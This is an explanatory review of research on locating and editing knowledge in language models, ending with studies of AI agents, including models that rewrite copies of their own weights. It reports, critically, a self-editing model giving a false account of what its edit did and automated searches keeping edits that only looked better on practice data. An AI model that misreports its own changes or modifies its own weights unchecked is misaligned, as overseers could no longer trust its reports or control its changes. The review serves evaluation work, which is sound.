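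Causal tracing can also point to different layers for the same fact, depending on the wording. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) reports that tracing pointed to layer 16 for "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", layer 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and layer 20 for a third wording. Tracing still helped to identify the last subject token and the MLP layers as good general targets. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, 2026) found that the same region works in models that fill in masked words instead of predicting the next one. But the best layers for editing only partly overlapped with the traced ones, so Park and Jo chose their edit layers by trying them.

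### Random heads can work as well

Researchers often treat a successful edit as evidence that they found the right component. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) tested this reasoning on truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads. An earlier method had selected 16 heads whose activations best distinguished true answers from false ones. Adding a fixed vector to these heads made the model more truthful, and doing the same to 16 random heads worked much less well.

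That result may overstate the case for the selected heads, because the fixed vector came from the same activations used to select them. Wang and Veitch instead trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads. Editing the selected heads this way worked about as well as fine-tuning the attention output weights in every layer, but editing random sets of heads often worked just as well.

They then trained edits to 24 randomly chosen heads, one head at a time. The edits to five of these heads matched the fine-tuned model, and none of the five had stood out in the original selection. A successful edit at one location is therefore weak evidence that the behaviour is localised there, especially if no one has optimised edits at other locations.

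### When the location does seem to matter

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, agree that causal tracing is a poor guide for editing but argue that other kinds of localisation do better. Methods that measure effects only on the output tend to find components that extract a fact and format it as an answer. Editing only those components may leave the fact in the model, where a different question can still retrieve it.

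Guo and colleagues therefore looked for the earlier "fact lookup" stage. For facts about which sport an athlete plays, they trained simple classifiers to read the sport from the activations after each layer. They chose the MLP layers where the classifiers' accuracy rose quickly, because information about the sport seems to enter the residual stream there. For facts from CounterFact, they used path patching to find MLP layers that feed the extraction components. They then fine-tuned only the chosen layers to give a new answer, and compared this with fine-tuning components chosen by causal tracing, random components or the whole model. Most of the localised versions had the same number of trainable parameters.

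The lookup edits carried over to multiple-choice questions much better than the other methods' edits did, on average across Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. When the researchers changed which sport the models associated with selected athletes, the lookup edits beat the other methods by more than 40 percentage points on these questions. The researchers also retrained the edited models on half of the original facts and tested them on the other half. The models recovered up to 63% of the facts they weren't retrained on after edits guided by causal tracing, but about 20% after lookup edits.

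The advantage did not appear in every task, and most methods did about equally well at changing the sport of every basketball, baseball or football player. The retraining test was informative for only one of the tasks, because the others made relearning either too easy or too hard. Still, the study compares locations directly and includes random MLP layers as a control. Its results need not contradict those of Hase and colleagues, who measured how well editing a layer works but not how well the edit lasts through retraining.

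Localisation can be tested more cleanly in a model where the storage location is known. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) trained two OLMo models on personal details of invented people and let those details change only randomly chosen weights. They then used several existing unlearning methods to remove some of the details. They scored localisation on a scale where 0.5 means a method's changes were unrelated to the correct weights and 1 means the changes identified them perfectly. The best existing method scored 0.515 on email addresses in the smaller model, and a simple method given the correct locations scored 0.915.

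Models edited with the informed method also leaked the fewest email addresses after further training designed to bring them back, though the best existing method was just as resistant on phone and licence numbers. This is good evidence that knowing the storage location can help. It is weaker evidence about methods that choose layers or heads, because the correct weights were scattered at random within each matrix, so even the best choice of layer could hardly have improved the score. Ordinary facts may also have no such well-defined location.

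### Choosing what to fine-tune

Other researchers use circuits to choose which parts of a model to train. Prakash, Ren and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to mathematical word problems in *Constructive Circuit Amplification*. They compared a correct solution with an incorrect one and found the token that leads the model towards the wrong answer. They then learned a mask that selects the attention heads and MLP neurons that promote the better token, and trained only those components. The table shows the percentage-point gain in accuracy on held-out problems with and without the mask. LoRA is a common fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added weights.

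| Model | Components in mask | With mask | Without mask | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.17% | 7.4 | 6.8 | 4.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 1.59% | 11.4 | 12.1 | 16.8 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 0.44% | 4.4 | 4.2 | 5.5 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.25% | 5.5 | 6.7 | 0.7 |

The method improved all four models, but removing the mask made little difference. Most of the benefit seems to come from finding the decisive token rather than the components. The mask didn't clearly reduce side effects either, since the largest drop on any general benchmark was 0.6 points with or without it. The mask helped more with a cruder way of choosing the token, where Gemma-2-9B lost 4.0 points on general-knowledge questions without the mask and 0.4 with it.

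*CircuitKIT* describes a similar result from an experiment that trained Llama-3.2-3B on yes-or-no questions, updating either the 30% of parameters ranked highest by circuit discovery or a random selection of the same size. Perplexity on ordinary text rose from 11.05 to 12.0–14.1 with the circuit, 11.7–13.9 with random parameters, and 14.2–22.0 after full fine-tuning. Training fewer parameters limited the rise, but choosing them by circuit discovery didn't limit it further, and the study reports no benefit on the task itself.

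*Adaptation Circuits for Compute-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) used attribution scores to choose which heads and MLP layers of an image model to fine-tune. This was the most accurate of seven fine-tuning methods at every checkpoint up to 35 epochs, and the most efficient alternative needed 1.1 to 3.6 times as much computation to reach the same accuracy. These figures compare whole methods, so they don't isolate the effect of choosing the right components.

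A circuit found before training may also point to the wrong components to edit. *Beyond Static Interpretability* (2026) argues that a model can't contain the mechanism for a task it hasn't learned, and tries to predict the circuit that training will produce. On the indirect object identification (IOI) task in Mistral-7B, the predicted circuit had more intermediate components than the one found before training.

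### Side effects of an edit

Checking whether the model gives the new answer on the edited prompt is only the first test of an edit, and even that result depends on how researchers measure it. Many studies count an edit as successful if the new answer becomes more likely than the old one, although the model may write neither. *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* (2025) tested an editor called MEND on 1,000 facts. MEND succeeded 51.5% of the time by the usual measure, but only 1.8% of the time when the model had to write the new answer and avoid the old one.

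If an edit moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the model should also say that the tower is in Italy. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) found that the main editing methods often fail to update such related facts, and that stating the new fact in the prompt worked better. Edits made with the ROME method also work in only one direction, so changing what the model says about the Space Needle doesn't change what it names as Seattle's landmark. Edits can also affect answers they shouldn't. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) tested edited models on questions with the opposite meaning and found that they still tended to give the inserted answer. This suggests that some edits link a subject to a word without storing the fact.

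Editing one fact can damage others. When Meng and colleagues changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine in a language model, some of the methods they compared with ROME also changed the field of another physicist, Robert Millikan, to medicine. Tests on randomly chosen facts usually miss this kind of damage, so researchers need to test facts about similar subjects.

*Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) applied ROME and MEMIT repeatedly to the same model. Performance declined slowly and then collapsed, and the collapses coincided with sudden jumps in the edited weights. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem in Llama-3-8B. Both MEMIT and AlphaEdit, a newer editor designed to protect existing knowledge, failed after about 2,000 sequential edits, but editing 10,000 facts together still worked.

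Their analysis bounds how far the weights can drift. The bound grows linearly with the number of edits if each edit ignores earlier ones, and logarithmically if the editor tries to preserve them. It doesn't grow if each update produces the same weights as editing all the facts together, and they derive such an update. *More Edits, More Stable* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the longest-lasting editors share a different safeguard, which rescales each new update using running statistics from previous ones. Removing it caused immediate collapse. Decay is therefore not inevitable, but an edit that passes its tests alone may still cause problems when combined with others.

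### Three different claims

Suppose that causal tracing places a fact in layers 16 to 20 of GPT-J and that ROME successfully changes it at layer 6. It is easy to confuse three claims about this result:

- **The component is causally involved.** Tracing supports this for layers 16 to 20. The edit at layer 6 adds little, because it may simply override what those layers contribute.
- **Editing the component works.** The new answer supports this for layer 6, provided that the edit also passes held-out tests for rephrasings, related facts and side effects.
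- **Editing it works better than editing elsewhere.** This needs edits of the same size at other locations, including random ones, with equal effort spent on optimising each.

Guo and colleagues provide some of the best evidence for the last claim, but it concerns how robust an edit is, not whether it works at all. An AI agent that finds a component and proposes a weight edit needs the same comparison before we can attribute its success to finding the right place.

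## AI agents that propose weight edits

People designed ROME and the other editing methods, and a fixed procedure then computed the new weights. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (2026), Takehi, Teoh and colleagues at MIT left both steps to an AI agent. They gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra another network's weights and a goal in ordinary language. Astra chose which weights to change and worked out their new values, without gradients or training loops. The researchers call this weight-space programming.

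### What Astra could use

Astra's tools varied widely between experiments. It read raw weights as text only for small networks. For language models it wrote Python programs, and in some cases it could also run the model. Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post is misleading*, objects that the summary of the results blurs this difference.

| Task | Weights in network | Python | Running the network | Result |
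|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name the game a network plays | 17,000 | no | no | 4 of 4 |
| Name the shape a network draws | 24,000 | no | no | 3 of 3 |
| Name a small transformer's training language | 7.2 million | yes | no | 3 of 3 |
| Repair a car controller | 172,000 | no | no, but saw one failed attempt | 0% to 100% success |
| Write game-playing networks | 20,000 | no | no | beat the longest-trained network in 1 of 3 games |
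| Write a Go network | 1.5 million | yes | 0 to 50 passes | beat two small trained networks |
| Find the sycophantic model in a pair | 270 million | yes | no | failed |
| Same, with attention patterns | 270 million | yes | up to 16 texts | 3 of 3 |
| Improve Qwen3.5-0.8B at maths | 0.8 billion | yes | up to 50 passes | 7.9% to 48.1% |
| Improve Gemma 3 270M at maths | 270 million | yes | up to 50 passes | 6.8% to at most 7.7% |

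A pass is one batch, which can contain hundreds of problems, so 50 passes allow a lot of testing.

### From reasoning loops to 131,072 weights

Qwen3.5-0.8B is a small language model that reasons in writing before it answers, and it often gets stuck repeating the same few lines. On MATH-500, a test of 500 maths problems, 93% of its answers reached the 32,768-token limit. The model's documentation warns about these loops. *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”* (2026) points out that Astra's prompt also mentioned looping as a possible issue, though the prompt did not suggest a repair.

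Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, used the released logs to reconstruct what Astra did:

1. It wrote four pairs of short texts. Each pair had a productive piece of reasoning and a looping version of it.
2. It ran all eight texts through the model and recorded the residual stream at one layer. Subtracting the productive average from the looping average, and scaling the result to length 1, gave a "loop direction" *u*.
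3. It reduced how much the MLPs in layers 15 and 19 write in that direction.

An MLP's output is a weighted sum of the columns of its last matrix. For each edited column *w*, Astra computed

*w′* = *w* − α(*u* · *w*)*u*

In an invented example, a column is (2, 1) and the loop direction is (1, 0). With α = 1, the column becomes (0, 1) and no longer writes in the loop direction. With α = 6, it becomes (−10, 1) and pushes the model strongly away from looping.

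Astra tested each version on a new batch of practice problems:

| Edit to layers 15 and 19 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | about 9% |
| All columns, α = 1 | 33% |
| All columns, α = 2 | 43% |
| All columns, α = 3 | 48% |
| Random direction | 12.5% |
| 64 columns per layer, α = 6 | 55% |

The last row shows the final edit, which uses the 64 columns in each layer that wrote the most in the loop direction on looping text. Each column has 1,024 entries, so the edit covers 2 × 64 × 1,024 = 131,072 weights, or 0.016% of the model.

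Astra therefore combined ablation with trial and error. Setting α to 1 ablates a single direction. This had a large effect compared with ablating a random direction, which is good evidence that the chosen direction contributes to the loops. Finding the direction took 15 minutes, but choosing the columns and the strength took about eight hours of testing. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) warns that an agent's edit can improve a benchmark score because the agent searched well, even if the agent did not understand the network.

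The edit also helped on tests that Astra was not asked to improve. Franzen (2026), in *'Like gene editing for neural networks'*, lists these results:

| Measure | Original | Edited |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 7.9% | 48.1% |
| GSM8K (school maths problems) | 13.8% | 67.1% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 21.0% | 62.3% |
| MATH-500 answers that reach the token limit | 93.0% | 33.1% |

The main result is reproducible. Barry measured 50.9% on MATH-500 for the model with Astra's edit, and *A Bias in Disguise* (Syed, 2026) measured 52.1%. But with a limit of 4,096 tokens, Syed found that the same model scored only 6.7%, compared with 39.5% for a small edit made with gradients. Astra's edit lets the model finish, but often only after many tokens.

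It is less clear how reliably Astra can find such an edit. *Weight-Space Programming* (Maier, 2026) reports only one run for each budget of passes. The run with 25 passes scored just 14.1% on MATH-500, and it scored lower on IFEval than the run with 10 passes (39.9% vs. 49.0%). The best run took 20.3 hours, including 4.7 hours of waiting during a service outage.

The edit probably removed an obstacle to abilities that Qwen already had. Astra's attempt on Gemma 3 270M supports this explanation, because that model rarely loops and Astra could barely improve it. Takehi and colleagues draw the same conclusion.

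### The car and the other small networks

The car controller also had an obvious defect. The car had to back up before it could clear a jump, but it drove straight at the slope and got stuck. After about a billion steps of training with PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, it failed all 256 test runs, according to 凤凰网's *GPT-6 Astra爆改Qwen大脑* (2026), a Chinese news report. Astra received the weights, a description of the scene and of the network's inputs and outputs, and a recording of one failure. It changed 3.5% of the weights in a single reply, and the car then succeeded in all 1,024 test runs.

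Astra could not run this network, so it could not patch activations or try out several edits. The car is therefore a better example than Qwen of an edit based on reading weights. But it is one edit to one small network, and Astra could see from the recording what was going wrong.

The reading tests were small too, and some included clues in the prompt. In the game test, the prompt labelled the input channels as the player, moving objects, rewards and obstacles. With those labels, player weights concentrated along the bottom row suggest a paddle, and therefore Breakout. Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*, repeated one of the game tests with a much smaller open model.

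The test on small transformers had a more convincing result. In all three models, Astra used the weights to identify the heads that copy earlier text, and its list exactly matched the heads identified by measurement. It used a method that Elhage and colleagues had already published. Telling a sycophantic version of Gemma from a normal one was harder. Astra failed all four times with the weights alone. It succeeded all three times when it could see attention patterns, but there is a one in eight chance of doing that by guessing.

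When Astra wrote networks from scratch, it designed an algorithm and then expressed it as weights, much as the Tracr compiler does. Its Breakout network calculates where the ball will land and moves the paddle there. It scored 517.4 points, compared with 25.3 for a network trained with PPO for 500 million steps. The trained networks did better in the other two games, by 55.2 to 53.2 in Asterix and 88.9 to 53.1 in Seaquest. *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (2026) found the same approach in a later test with unpublished games and describes the results as programs in network form. Writing such a program takes skill, but it does not require understanding trained weights. *WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) found that the best agents could read small networks and write working controllers but could not yet patch language models.

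### Sixteen searches in two Qwen models

Hu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Weight-Space Programming*, tested how far the Qwen result extends. They ran 16 searches with GPT-6 Astra, covering seven benchmarks and two models, Qwen3.5-0.8B and Qwen3.5-9B. Each search allowed 50 model queries and up to 300 Python analyses. A query could either have the model answer practice questions or return its token probabilities and activations on a given text.

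Astra could not use gradients, fit weights to a loss step by step, search the internet or simulate the model in Python. It also could not edit the token embeddings or the output layer, or simply rescale a whole matrix. The causal tests in these searches were part of Astra's instructions, which were to find the components responsible for a failure and show that changing them had the predicted effect.

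In the main maths search, Astra started by asking the 0.8B model 128 questions, and 111 of the answers hit the token limit. It then tried changes on the same 48 problems:

| Change | Correct answers out of 48 |
|---|---|
| None | 6 |
| Layer 15, head 7 set to zero | 8 |
| Layer 23, head 5 set to zero | 5 |
| 24 MLP neurons linked to repetition set to zero | 10 |
| Layer 23, neuron 40 redirected | 1 |
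| Layer 23, neuron 507 redirected | 20 |
| Layer 23, neuron 507 set to zero | 4 |
| Layer 23, neuron 507 redirected at random | 10 |

The successful edit changes what one MLP neuron writes to the residual stream. Astra took the output directions for words such as "Wait", "However" and "Maybe", subtracted those for words such as "Therefore" and "Next", and called the result a doubt direction. It then subtracted this direction from neuron 507's column of weights. When the neuron's activation is positive, it now pushes the model away from expressing doubt. After rounding, the edit changed 1,023 of the column's 1,024 values.

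This edit raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 8.35% to 37.80%. Setting neuron 507 to zero had not helped, so there is no sign that the neuron was causing the loops. Astra seems to have given it a new function instead of repairing a faulty one. Astra used ablation to guide its early search, but found the edit that worked by trying a new direction at different places and strengths.

Two more searches for the same task found very different edits:

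| Search | Values changed | Form of the edit | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main | 1,023 | one column | 29.45 points |
| Second | 1,037,572 | rank-one change to the whole matrix | 5.00 points |
| Third | 1,981,083 | rank-one change to the whole matrix | 27.30 points |

All three searches changed the same MLP matrix in layer 23, so they partly agreed on where to edit. The second search was not an exact repeat, because its instructions focused on loops for the first 46 of its 50 queries. Even so, a researcher who ran only one of the searches could have concluded either that the method hardly works or that it works very well.

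The next table gives held-out accuracy before and after the edits. An asterisk marks the rows and columns where Astra rejected the edit and submitted the original weights.

| Benchmark | Qwen3.5-0.8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 8.35 → 37.80 | 97.70 → 97.35* |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 25.25 → 29.67 | 80.05 → 81.06* |
| MedXpertQA (medicine) | 10.57 → 10.81* | 34.57 → 33.46* |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 34.17 → 35.07* | 82.89 → 82.15* |
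| IFEval (instructions) | 21.40 → 58.12 | 89.30 → 91.14 |
| SciBench (science problems) | 1.38 → 18.49 | 72.46 → 75.49 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 0.00 → 0.00 | 1.54 → 3.08 |

Only the small model made large gains. The 9B model gained at most about three points, and its SciCode gain was one more task solved out of 65. It had less room to improve on some of these tests, but that can't explain the lack of progress on MedXpertQA, where it scored only 34.57%.

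Much of the improvement again seems to come from stopping answers from running too long. The maths edit raised the small model's SciBench score by 20.10 points, more than the 17.11 points from the edit Astra made for SciBench, as we would expect if one general fault was lowering the model's scores on both tests. The 9B model's IFEval edit multiplied one column by −32. In 1,920 practice answers, it cut the number that ran out of tokens from 58 to 2 and raised the number of correct answers by 32.

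Shorter answers are not always more accurate. One edit for the small model on medical questions reduced cut-off answers from 502 to 296 out of 3,072, but correct answers also fell, from 1,376 to 1,356. Astra kept the original weights in that search and in five others. This is a good sign, because the best practice results were often misleading. In the 9B maths search, one edit gained 29.69 points on a practice batch but lost 0.35 points on MATH-500. An agent that always submitted the edit with the highest practice score would have made some of these models worse.

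### Agents and mechanistic analysis on the same flaw

*Weight-space programming and mechanistic interpretability for model editing in particle physics* (Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and Petersen, 2026) compares agents with researchers who had first located a flaw. The model, OmniLearned, classifies jets, which are sprays of particles from high-energy collisions. A particle with almost no energy should not affect the classification, but adding one photon with 0.1% of a jet's momentum reduced the share of W-boson jets that the model accepted from 80% to 54%.

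The researchers used activation patching to find where this happens. Restoring head 6 in block 7 to its output on the original jet removed 58% of the change, and two other heads accounted for 19% and 17%. They traced the flaw to the training data, where one dataset included weaker neutral particles than another, so the model had learned to treat a weak neutral particle as a sign of which dataset a jet came from. They then trained sparse autoencoders on the inputs to the three heads and removed one learned direction from each head's weights.

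The agents ran on Claude Opus 5.5. They had the weights, the code and 50 queries, but did not know where the flaw was. Some could also request target predictions, the original model's answers when the weak neutral particles are left out. These agents added particles of varying type, energy and momentum to jets until they worked out which ones did not affect the target predictions. The researchers had instead found the responsible heads by patching.

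Most agents then built a small detector for weak neutral particles in an early MLP layer and used it to hide those particles from attention. None of their edits acted mainly on head 6 in block 7. As with ROME, a good place to edit was not necessarily the one patching had identified.

The table compares the methods on the smallest version of OmniLearned. The agent rows give the median of three runs. The third column shows how strongly the model still responds to changes that should matter, so the ideal is 1.

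| Method | Share of flaw remaining | Response to real changes | Weights changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0.06 | 0.90 | 63,240 |
| Sparse-autoencoder edit | 0.11 | 0.78 | 1,533 |
| Agent told only about the flaw | 0.14 | 0.95 | 539 |
| Agent with target predictions | 0.05 | 1.01 | 10,122 |

The agents given target predictions did best, but they had examples of exactly how the repaired model should behave. The agents told only about the flaw are a fairer comparison with the sparse-autoencoder edit. They removed about as much of the flaw as that edit did, without being told where it was, and disturbed the model less.

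Mechanistic knowledge still saved time. A third group of agents was given the cause of the flaw and the exact rule for which particles to ignore. After ten queries, all three of its runs were close to the target predictions, compared with one of the three runs given only the predictions. By the end, the two groups did about equally well.

Both the agents' edits and the sparse-autoencoder edit also helped with a task that had not been used to make them. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues trained a new output head to predict a jet's mass. With the original model, the extra photon changed the head's prediction by 10.6 GeV (a unit of energy that physicists also use for mass). The change was 1.1 GeV after either kind of edit, but 5.0 GeV after fine-tuning. This suggests that both kinds of edit corrected something in the shared part of the model. But the agents were less consistent than the table implies.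 The same prompt produced edits of between 142 and 10,267 weights, and the remaining error differed by up to a factor of three.

### A model that edits a copy of itself

In these studies, a strong model edited a weaker or more specialised one. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3.5 models with 2 to 27 billion parameters edited copies of themselves. The editing model stays unchanged. It can run Python up to 200 times and use 20 passes to read the copy's hidden states or to compare the edited and unedited copies on the same problems. The program blocks gradients and optimisers.

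The model receives a good deal of help. Each session starts with a report on how many answers run out of tokens or end in repetition. The model also has a tool that weakens a matrix's output along a chosen direction, the same operation Astra used on Qwen3.5-0.8B. It still has to choose the direction, the matrix and the strength. The 27B model did this by comparing hidden states, editing where it found a difference and keeping changes that passed its tests. This is closer to guided trial and error than to locating a fault by patching.

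The best edit raised the 27B model's accuracy by 6.6 points on 490 held-out problems, with eight answers per problem. It came from a series of eight sessions in which the model had to test its edit on reserved problems before deciding whether to submit it. The model withdrew its edit in five sessions, and two of the three edits it submitted performed significantly better than the original model. Every session started from the original weights, so later edits did not build on earlier ones, although Fan and colleagues emphasise that accuracy rose and never fell over the series.

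They also argue that this ability emerges with scale. The 2B model made no edit, the 4B model withdrew edits that had broken it, and the 9B model submitted one that lowered its accuracy from 47.5% to zero. But each of these models had only one session on its own weights, and the 27B model also withdrew its edit in its first session. Its successful sessions used a shorter token limit, which left time for more tests.

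The second task gives a more even comparison. Fan and colleagues replaced eight rows of one MLP matrix with random values about 200 times as large as normal, and told the model only that some weights were corrupt. The damaged 27B copy solved none of the test problems. The 27B model found the matrix and wrote new values, which raised the copy's accuracy to 33%, while the 4B and 9B models' repairs left their copies at zero. The 27B model used only text problems to find its repair, but the repair also restored 83% of the original accuracy on image tasks. This shows that a model can partly repair severe damage without the original weights. But values this large should stand out in a simple check of the matrix, unlike most faults from training.

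## Checking that an agent's weight edit works for the stated reason

An edit can raise a model's score even if the agent that made it was wrong about why. Checking an edit therefore means testing whether it helps on data the agent has not seen, whether it helps more than a simpler change would, and whether the agent's explanation is true. An edit can pass one of these tests and fail the others. GPT-6 Astra's maths edit to Qwen3.5-0.8B is the best-studied case because several groups have rerun it with extra controls.

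### Does the edit help on new data?

An agent that tries many edits and keeps the one with the best practice score is partly selecting for luck. Suppose a model gets half of all questions right, and an agent tests 20 edits that do nothing, each on a fresh set of 50 questions. Chance gives each score a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points, so the best of the 20 will score about 63% on average, a false gain of 13 points. With 500 questions per edit, the false gain shrinks to about 4 points.

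*Self-WSP* (Ling, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) measured how often an automatic search keeps bad edits. In the study, Qwen3.5-0.8B edits its own weights. The model reads statistics about one or two weight tensors (arrays of weights) and proposes a change, such as multiplying a block of values by some number. A fixed program applies the change to a copy and tests it on two batches of practice questions. The program keeps the edit if the copy solves enough extra questions in total and does no worse on either batch. The edited model then proposes the next change.

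Of 11,580 proposals, 69% were invalid, mostly because they repeated an earlier edit or rescaled a whole tensor, which the rules forbid. The program kept 12% of the valid edits. When each batch had 32 questions and one extra correct answer was enough to keep an edit, accuracy on separate validation questions fell in more than 40% of the rounds that kept one. Using batches of 128 questions and requiring a gain of three correct answers helped, but accuracy still fell in a third of such rounds on competition maths.

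Selection also affects which runs people hear about. In *Self-WSP*, the best run that started from the original model raised accuracy on GSM8K from 11.8% to 61.0%. Six runs that Ling and colleagues had picked in advance gained 24.7 points on average, about half the best run's gain.

Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Manufacture and Scale Looped Transformers via Weight Rewriting*, gave their agent a stricter rule. Their model, Ouro-1.4B, is a looped transformer, which passes each token through the same stack of layers several times. It was trained with four passes, and its accuracy falls steeply with many more. The agent had the model's weights, a limited number of test requests and 900 practice problems, split into two halves. It saw every answer on the "tune" half, but only overall accuracy and the uncertainty of any change on the "check" half. It was told to keep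 an edit only if the check half confirmed the improvement.

Only one of four rounds ended with a confirmed edit. That round started from a model whose MLP updates the researchers had enlarged by 10%. The agent then cut the output weights by 20% for five tokens, all spellings of "wait" or "Hmm". The table gives the average accuracy on GSM8K and MATH-500, which the agent never saw.

| Passes through the layers | Original | MLP updates enlarged | With the agent's edit |
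|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 68.1% | 68.6% | 72.0% |
| 4 | 64.7% | 70.0% | 71.8% |
| 6 | 60.7% | 63.3% | 68.4% |
| 8 | 48.5% | 53.4% | 57.5% |
| 12 | 19.2% | 20.9% | 28.3% |

At four passes, most of the gain came from the starting point, and the agent's own contribution was not statistically significant, though it was in the other rows. The check half does not remove luck completely. An agent can look at its totals after every attempt and eventually find an edit that passes by chance, so the final test on unseen benchmarks is still necessary.

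A narrow pass on practice data is another warning sign. In *Scalpel and Brush* (Koltcov, Ignatenko and colleagues, 2026), an agent running on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash repaired or shrank a small maths model. Of its eight final versions for differential equations, three failed on one held-out set and two on the other. Every version that failed had passed the practice test by less than the score for one problem, while the versions with larger margins passed both held-out tests.

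Some edits show no benefit when researchers freeze them and test them on new problems. In *Reasoning Again with a Quarter of the Experts* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 used only development problems to design an edit that would stop repetition loops in a pruned model. In a single test on held-out problems, the edited model scored 4.8 points lower. The uncertainty range ran from a loss of 12.9 points to a gain of 3.2, so the edit may have had no effect.

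### Does it beat a simpler change?

The simplest comparison is with a random edit of the same size. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Writing Weights or Training Them?*, ran this comparison on two spatial tasks with Qwen3.5-0.8B. In one, the model is told where an observer stands and which way they face, and must say whether a landmark is ahead, behind, left or right. In the other, StepGame, it must combine several statements about relative positions. They started from Astra's published maths edit and asked Astra to improve the model further on these tasks.

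| Version of the model | Observer task (of 128) | StepGame (of 200) |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0 | 39 |
| Published edit | 34 | 69 |
| Published edit with its changes shuffled, two tries | 1 and 3 | 39 and 40 |
| Published edit plus Astra's further edit | 31 | 65 |
| Published edit plus a random edit | 26 | 67 |

Astra's further edit did not improve on the model it started from, and its effect was indistinguishable from the random edit's. The published edit did pass a random control. Shuffling its changes within each matrix kept their sizes but removed the whole gain, so the gain depends on where the changes fall. The score of 34 is only two points above what always giving the most common answer would score, so it is not evidence of spatial reasoning. As in maths, the published edit mainly let the model finish its answers.

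If finishing is the main benefit, a change of settings might provide it without any edit. Maier pointed out that the original study lacked this comparison, and Yang, Wang and Bai (2026), in *Steering Out of the Loop*, later made it. They ran the unedited model with eight changes to how it generates text, including these five:

| Setting | MATH-500 | GSM8K | Average tokens on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
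| Unedited, usual settings | 7.6% | 13.7% | 30,900 |
| Higher temperature (more random sampling) | 17.6% | 33.2% | 29,600 |
| Penalty for repeated tokens | 22.8% | 43.1% | 27,000 |
| Reasoning cut off when a loop appears | 33.6% | 53.0% | 10,900 |
| Higher probability of ending the reasoning | 39.6% | 58.2% | 18,800 |
| Thinking mode off | 48.6% | 58.1% | 8,300 |
| Astra's edit, usual settings | 51.7% | 67.6% | 21,900 |

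Turning off thinking mode, in which the model reasons at length before it answers, raises the MATH-500 score from 7.6 to 48.6. The edit raises it from 7.6 to 51.7, so turning off thinking mode recovers 93% of the edit's gain. It recovers 82% on GSM8K and 56% on the maths questions in MMLU-Pro.

The edited model is still more reliable per answer, but it writes much more. Yang, Wang and Bai ran the unedited model four times on each MATH-500 problem with thinking mode off and took a majority vote. This scored 56.1% and used no more tokens than the edited model. Voting tied with the edit on GSM8K but scored 5.5 points lower on the MMLU-Pro questions.

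They also asked whether the edit lets the model solve anything new. With its usual settings, the unedited model ran out of tokens on all four attempts at each of 426 MATH-500 problems. It solved all but 101 of these when given 32 attempts spread over the eight changed settings. Given 32 attempts at each of the remaining 101, the edited model solved 36, and the unedited model with thinking mode off solved 55. GSM8K also had 101 such problems, of which the edited model solved 41 and the unedited model with thinking mode off solved 59.

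This adds to the evidence from Gemma that the edit mostly released abilities the model already had. It doesn't rule out a small new ability on MATH-500, where the test has limited power. A version trained on a larger model's solutions, which should have learned something new, beat the unedited model with thinking mode off on GSM8K but not on MATH-500.

Gradient training is a stronger baseline than a random edit. Syed collected correct answers that Qwen3.5-0.8B had written with thinking mode off, found the weights with the largest gradients on those answers, and trained only those weights. The table gives accuracy on MATH-500 with thinking mode on and a limit of 4,096 tokens.

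| Weights trained | Where | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 15.4% |
| 140 | largest gradients | 39.0% |
| 1,398 | largest gradients | 42.9% |
| 1,398 | random positions | 16.3% |
| 139,750 | random positions | 43.4% |

The positions of the trained weights mattered when there were only 1,398 of them, but with 139,750, slightly more than Astra changed, random positions worked too. An edit can therefore change a tiny share of a model's weights and still be so large that its location is weak evidence of where the loops come from.

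Astra's edit did better at the original limit of 32,768 tokens, with 52.1% accuracy against 45.7% for the best gradient edit at full strength. Combining Astra's edit with a half-strength gradient edit raised accuracy to 62.2%, so the two edits seem to help in partly different ways.

A comparison on the target task alone can also undervalue an agent's edit. Yang, Huang and colleagues trained small LoRA adapters on worked solutions to their two spatial tasks. The smallest adapter scored 128 out of 128 on the observer task and about 198 out of 200 on StepGame. But every adapter tested on questions about which of two points is closer reduced accuracy from over 90% to between 0% and 2%, because the model applied the StepGame method to those questions. The published edit did not have this side effect.

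Random edits can compete with a model's chosen edits when a flaw is this easy to disturb. Ling and colleagues replaced their editor with a program that proposed random edits and gave it the same number of tries. The best model from this random search scored 32.8% on GSM8K, against 31.9% for the model that edited itself. On MATH-500, random search found no improvement, while self-editing reached 17.3%. They haven't tried random search with the interface that produced their 61.0% result, so we don't know how much of that gain depended on the model's choices.

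### Is the explanation true?

That 61.0% result came from an edit with a false explanation. The model read that the average of one tensor was −1.979. It multiplied a second tensor by this number and added the number to the first. Its explanation was that someone had mistakenly multiplied the weights by −1.9795 and that the edit would undo this. Undoing a multiplication requires division, so the edit did the opposite of what the explanation described.

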